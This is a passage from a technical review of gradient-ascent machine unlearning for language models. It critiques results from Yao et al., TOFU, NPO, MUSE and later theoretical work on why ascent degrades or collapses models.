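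The Harry Potter leak rates before unlearning, including Llama 2's 81%, may also overstate how much the models copied. OPT-1.3B leaked on only 15% of prompts after training on the book, but on 78% after further fine-tuning on BookCorpus, which should not have taught it any more Harry Potter. Yao and colleagues explain that the extra training made it write longer passages about Harry Potter that were "pure hallucinations". If so, the measure counts invented text as leaked text. The rates after unlearning are more trustworthy, because a diversity of 0.007 means about one distinct token in 140, and a repeated character can't reveal the book.

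In the hallucination test, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model can succeed without learning any facts, by recognizing which questions resemble the forget set and not answering them. They describe HaluEval's questions as intentionally misleading and TruthfulQA's as straightforward, and they expect the model to use that difference. But TruthfulQA's creators designed it to measure how often models repeat human falsehoods, with questions such as what happens if you go outdoors in cold weather with wet hair. The KL term pulls the model toward its original answers to such questions, including the false ones.

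About 10% of answers still counted as hallucinations, which Yao and colleagues take as a sign that this task is harder. But diversity was as low as 0.001, so some of those answers may have been counted only because of how the similarity measure scores nearly empty text.

### Effects on normal answers

To measure utility, Yao and colleagues used a separate reward model to score the quality of normal answers (higher is better) and measured how similar the answers were to the original model's. In the harmful-answer test with ascent and the KL term, the reward fell slightly for OPT-1.3B, from −3.60 to −3.84, and more for Llama 2, from −3.34 to −4.25. Yao and colleagues describe utility as similar to the original model's in both cases.

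These scores come from TruthfulQA and BookCorpus, the same datasets that the KL term uses to keep the model's outputs close to the original's. Yao and colleagues did not run a broad set of benchmarks as Jang and colleagues did, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed. The small models were also weak before unlearning. When asked what "AD" means in the Gregorian calendar, the original OPT-1.3B gave a muddled answer about the first day of the year. The unlearned model gave a different wrong answer, which lowers a score for answer quality only slightly.

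It is unclear whether the mismatch loss protects utility. The claim that it does appears in earlier versions of the paper and in the conference slides, but not in the NeurIPS text. In most of the comparisons, Yao and colleagues changed other settings along with the mismatch loss. For OPT-1.3B they also cut the learning rate to a tenth, and for Llama 2 on harmful answers they multiplied the ascent weight by forty. They kept the listed settings fixed in only two comparisons, both on Llama 2. Adding the mismatch loss slightly lowered the reward and raised the similarity on the Harry Potter task, but raised the reward and lowered the similarity on the hallucination task.

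### The comparison with RLHF and the fixed refusal

Yao and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method achieves "better alignment performance than RLHF with just 2% of its computational time". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of making models helpful and safe. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then trains a reward model on people's preferences, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Yao and colleagues ran all three stages on OPT-1.3B with mostly default settings. They also tested a version of their own method that replaces the random answers with one fixed refusal, "I can't assist it."

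| OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers, forget set (%) | Harmful answers, unseen questions (%) | Diversity, forget set | Reward on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 53 | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34 | 38 | 0.801 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4 | 7.5 | 0.868 | −3.21 |
| Ascent + KL | 1 | 3 | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| Ascent + KL + mismatch | 6 | 7 | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| Ascent + KL + fixed refusal | 1 | 3 | 0.864 | −3.26 |

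The claim that unlearning beats RLHF rests mainly on a harmful-answer rate of 1% against RLHF's 4%, or two answers against eight among 200 questions. Yao and colleagues ran no statistical tests, which they say would have cost too much. The model that scored 1% mostly returned whitespace, and a program that returned an empty string to every question would score 0% without any training. With mismatch, the method did slightly worse than RLHF on the forget set and about equally well on unseen questions. In their slides, Yao and colleagues more cautiously call the performance "comparable". The saving in computing time is much clearer than any gain in safety.

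Yao and colleagues defend blank answers by arguing that a developer with little money for writers or computing should stop harmful answers first, because one bad answer can destroy trust that hundreds of good ones have built. This argument is reasonable if only harmful questions get blank answers, but they acknowledge in the NeurIPS version that the method may make the model refuse normal questions too. In one of their samples, both unlearned versions of a model fail to answer a question about where the Pilgrims first landed.

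The fixed refusal addresses the complaint about blanks more directly. It matches the 1% and 3% of ascent with KL and gives the user a readable sentence. Its high diversity score means little, because a short sentence contains few repeated words even if the model gives it every time. This version also needs a good answer to copy, though a single sentence takes almost no effort to write.

Yao and colleagues didn't test the refusal and KL terms without ascent. Training on the refusal might have stopped most of the harmful answers by itself, so the experiment can't show how much ascent contributed. The mismatch results can't show this either.

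They also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to detect nonsense in the model's output and replace it with the refusal. They did this for the samples printed in the NeurIPS version, so many of the refusals there came from this filter. The February 2024 version shows whitespace in the same places. A company that checks every output this way could check for harmful answers directly and leave the model unchanged, although nonsense may be easier to detect than harm.

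## Later tests and theory: how ascent damages the model

Neither Jang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues had a model retrained without the forget set, so they couldn't check whether ascent had removed the right amount. Because later researchers added the forget set themselves during fine-tuning, they could compare the unlearned model with one fine-tuned without it.

### TOFU and its two scores

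In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, covering details such as birthplace, parents' jobs and book titles. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

Their first score, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

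R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

Taking the root adjusts for the answer's token length. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, R is 0.5. A model that was never trained on information about the author should assign the correct and wrong answers about the same probability, with R near 1. Maini and colleagues compute these ratios for the unlearned and retrained models and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 conventionally counts as a pass. The test detects differences in both directions, so a model can fail by forgetting too much or too little.

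The second score, utility, combines three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one bad result can lower utility sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of about 0.08, although their ordinary average is 0.71.

Maini and colleagues tested plain ascent and two versions with a retain term on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. When they removed 1% of the authors, Llama's utility looked stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. No method exceeded 0.05, even after ten passes over the forget set. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but were unusable. Gibberish could appear after only two passes, even with a retain term. One such model wrote that an author had "a successful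 Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

### The sixth step

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the same process more closely in *Negative Preference Optimization*, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Removing 1% of the authors took 12 updates, and they scored the model after each one. Forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply, with both plain ascent and ascent with a retain term. When they removed 5% or 10% of the authors, it peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to almost zero.

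By the end of training, the models had mostly stopped producing language. In the 5% test, the model trained using ascent with a retain term answered a question about an author it was meant to forget with "narr narr narr narr". In another sample, the model trained using plain ascent produced the same syllable when asked who the first US president was. The model trained with a retain term correctly named George Washington, then continued with "narrative narrator narrative narrator".

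Unlike Maini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that some baseline methods passed the 0.05 threshold on the 1% task. They reported each method at its best epoch, which may explain part of the difference. The 1% task has only 40 questions, too few to detect small differences reliably, so a pass there is weaker evidence than a pass on the 10% task.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Plain ascent reduced utility, measured by answers to questions about the retain set, from 55.2 to 0 on the news and from 66.9 to 0 on the books.

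The peak at step six shows that stopping earlier, as Jang and colleagues did, can give a much better model than the final one. But Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the best stopping point comes, and locating it by forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. Lee and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch in which utility fell below the retrained model's, but because they checked only once per pass through the forget set, utility under plain ascent had already fallen to zero.

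A retain term recovers more utility, but it can also undo the forgetting. On the news articles, ascent alone reduced utility to 0. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised it to 27.3, and a KL term raised it to 44.8. But with the KL term, the model still scored 50.2 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model.

### Reruns in 2026

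Ascent also makes newer models collapse. Yin and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B. With plain ascent, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, and utility ended at 0.000. Adding a retain term kept utility at 0.470, more than the 0.300 they report for NPO, Zhang and colleagues' replacement loss. The best methods in the comparison kept about 0.6. None of the 14 methods in the main 1B comparison passed the forget-quality test. At 8B, the model trained with ascent and a retain term also lost its general knowledge, scoring at most 0.09 for overlap with the correct answers about real authors and world facts. The larger size did not prevent this damage, although Jang and colleagues' results might suggest that it would.

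Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, also reran TOFU, using their own formulas for utility and forgetting. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Utility, 1% | Forgetting, 1% | Utility, 5% | Forgetting, 5% | Utility, 10% | Forgetting, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.8 | 3.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Ascent + training on retain set | 66.6 | 69.5 | 29.3 | 3.9 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
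| Ascent + KL | 67.8 | 68.7 | 20.1 | 5.4 | 54.4 | 11.2 |
| NPO + training on retain set | 64.1 | 71.1 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 73.0 |

Ascent with a retain term did about as well as NPO when there were only two authors to forget, but much worse on forgetting when there were ten or twenty. The forgetting score partly depends on the variety of tokens in the output, so a model that repeats one syllable scores badly even if it reveals nothing. The scores near zero therefore don't necessarily mean that the model retained information about the authors.

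Zare Zade and colleagues also removed groups of authors one after another, as a company would if it kept receiving deletion requests. Ascent collapsed immediately, even with training on the retain set. Jang and colleagues had found that splitting 128 sequences into four groups protected the model, but they stopped each round at a forgetting threshold.

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for ascent. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, plain ascent barely changed utility, from 0.635 to 0.633. But forget quality was only 0.014, so the model was still easy to distinguish from a retrained one. Ascent therefore doesn't always cause collapse, though avoiding collapse doesn't make the unlearning successful. A method listed as LLMU, the usual abbreviation for Yao and colleagues' three-loss objective, reached a forget quality of 0.054 with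 similar utility.

### How fast the model moves away

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the strength of ascent's push, which does not fade as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. They prove how far this takes a much simpler model, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ_t the parameters after t steps, n the number of forget examples and η the learning rate. For ascent,

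C₁ηt/√n ≤ ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ C₂ηt/√n

and for NPO,

C₃√n · log(C₄ηt/n + 1) ≤ ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ C₃√n · log(C₅ηt/n + 1)

The constants do not depend on t, and the distance counts only parameter changes that affect predictions on the forget set. The distance therefore grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by about 100 under ascent. If ηC/n is 1, where C is the constant inside the logarithm, the same increase only doubles the distance under NPO, because log 101 is 4.6 and log 10,001 is 9.2.

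The proof requires the model to have at least as many parameters as there are forget examples. It also requires the forget inputs to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that changing the prediction for one hardly affects the others, and it covers only a setting with no retain set. So it explains the speed of the divergence in a simple case, but it doesn't prove that a language model must collapse or predict when one would.

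NPO, short for negative preference optimization, adapts a method for training on human preferences. That method learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and NPO keeps only the rejected one. Its loss on an answer is

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π_ref is the original model's probability and β is a setting, often 0.1. The gradient is the same as ascent's, multiplied by a weight:

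W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as ascent. If the answer becomes ten billion times less likely than it was, then with β = 0.1, (π/π_ref)^β is 0.1 and W is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. A 30-token answer becomes this unlikely once the probability of each token has fallen by a little more than half. Setting β close to zero keeps W near 1, which makes NPO behave almost like ascent.

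In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, only NPO-based methods passed the forget-quality test when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's utility. After they tuned the weight of the retain term, this method also passed at 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55. The retain term improved both forgetting and utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. When they asked their model about a forgotten author's father, who was an occupational therapist, it replied in a normal sentence that he was a blacksmith. But a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information, and further training or a different prompt can sometimes bring it back.

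Later tests were less favorable to NPO. Lee and colleagues found that NPO without a retain term reduced utility to 0 on both the news and the books, as ascent had. NPO diverges logarithmically, which is slow but has no upper limit, so it can still ruin a model if training goes on long enough.

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether. They first train the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL term on the retain set, and then move the original parameters in the opposite direction:

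θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorized)

The memorizing stage uses ordinary descent, which slows down as it succeeds, and α sets how far to go. The best version had a utility of 0.653 and a forget quality of 0.068, just above the threshold. The user still has to choose α, because doubling it from 4 to 8 lowered forget quality.

### When the first step goes the wrong way

A slower method helps only if it starts in the right direction, and TOFU had already given reason to doubt that it does. When Maini and colleagues used ascent with a retain term to remove 5% of the invented authors, answers about the remaining ones got worse in almost the same way as answers about the removed ones. Answers about real authors suffered less, and general facts hardly changed. Ascent did more damage on text that more closely resembled the forget set.

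Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, study this overlap mathematically. They start with a forget set chosen at random from the training data. As Golatkar and colleagues had pointed out, a retrained model can still get unseen examples right, and on a random set it should do about as well as on any test set. With a forget set F, the probability that its two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

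2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forget examples drawn from the same distribution as the test set, the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its expected accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. If the model is 90% accurate on its test set, ascent that lowers its accuracy on the forget set to 20% has therefore moved it away from the retrained model.

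Their stronger result concerns logistic regression, with an exponential loss as a more tractable substitute for the usual one. It covers ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set. Suppose there are 900 retain examples and 100 forget examples, and that a certain feature occurs in 100 of the first group and 5 of the second, always pointing to the same class. The feature occurs in 10.5% of the full data but 11.1% of the retain set, so a retrained model should rely on it slightly more than the original does. Ascent sees only that the feature helps predict 5% of the forget set, and subtracts that from 11.1%. With a regularization strength of 0.01, their formulas give the feature these weights:

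| Model | Weight of the feature |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.78 |
| Retrained | 1.81 |
| Ascent with descent on the retain set | 1.44 |

Retraining raises the weight above its original value, but ascent lowers it. Even the first step goes the wrong way, so early stopping can't help, and leaving the model alone would be better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove this only for certain forget-set sizes and for data with a very simple structure, not for neural networks in general.

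They also construct a small example in which later training on the retain set may not repair the damage. Four identical data points belong to one class, and the user asks to forget two of them. Ascent on those two exactly cancels descent on the other two, so the model learns as if all four had disappeared. The resulting rule classifies 10 of the 12 remaining points correctly, whereas retraining gets 11 right. This rule is a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss, so gradient descent from there can stay stuck.

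Their experiments use image classifiers, not language models. For each setting, they compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed little or broke the networks. Plain ascent sometimes worked when the forget set was just ten random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. They warn that trying enough settings and reporting the best can make ascent look successful.

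### Equal loss, different outputs

Stopping ascent when the forget loss reaches that of a retrained model, even if that value can be estimated, doesn't ensure that the two models behave alike. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) shows this with small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits and then made to forget every example of one digit. Four unlearning methods ended with nearly the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the resulting networks recognized the digit any more. Yet the average difference between their logits and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509, a factor of about 58. The two extremes were a variant of NPO and a method that removes the part of each update that would affect the retain set.

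Plain ascent was not among those four, but Zhao and colleagues tested it separately on 200 random images. When they tuned it to match the retrained model's forget loss, test accuracy was 90.2%, against 90.7% after retraining. The KL divergence between its outputs and the retrained model's on the forget set was 0.075, compared with 0.057 for ascent with a retain term. Early stopping can therefore work reasonably well on a small network when the target is known. When they let plain ascent run until it settled, with only a penalty on large parameters to limit it, the divergence was between 0.7 and 3.

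For linear regression, they derive the exact difference between retraining and minimizing the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. Consider a model that fits one number to ten measurements. Nine retain measurements average 10, and the one to forget is 20. The original model's estimate is 11 and the retrained model's is 10. Unlearning with weight ρ gives

θ = (90 − 20ρ) / (9 − ρ)

The final estimate is exactly 10 at ρ = 0, 8.75 at ρ = 1, and 5 at ρ = 3, and it falls without limit as ρ approaches 9. Any active ascent pushes the estimate past the correct value, because the retain term alone would have reached it. This holds once training has settled. A short run might still benefit from ascent, since the retain term alone can take a long time to remove something the model has memorized.

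Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a small forget weight, ρ. They choose ρ separately for each forget set, making it smaller when the forget examples could have a large effect on the model. Training remained stable for all 330 forget sets they tried, and ascent with a retain term ended close to the retrained model. But the average ρ was only about 0.001. They made the retrained model by training the original for 500 more steps on the retain set, and they ran unlearning for 500 steps from the same start. With such a small ρ, the two procedures are almost identical, so the close match is little evidence that ascent itself was useful.

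The formula is exact only for linear regression, and for neural networks it is an approximation near the retrained model. On TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, Zhao and colleagues could partly predict which retain examples unlearning would disturb most (rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ordering), but not how large the disturbance would be.
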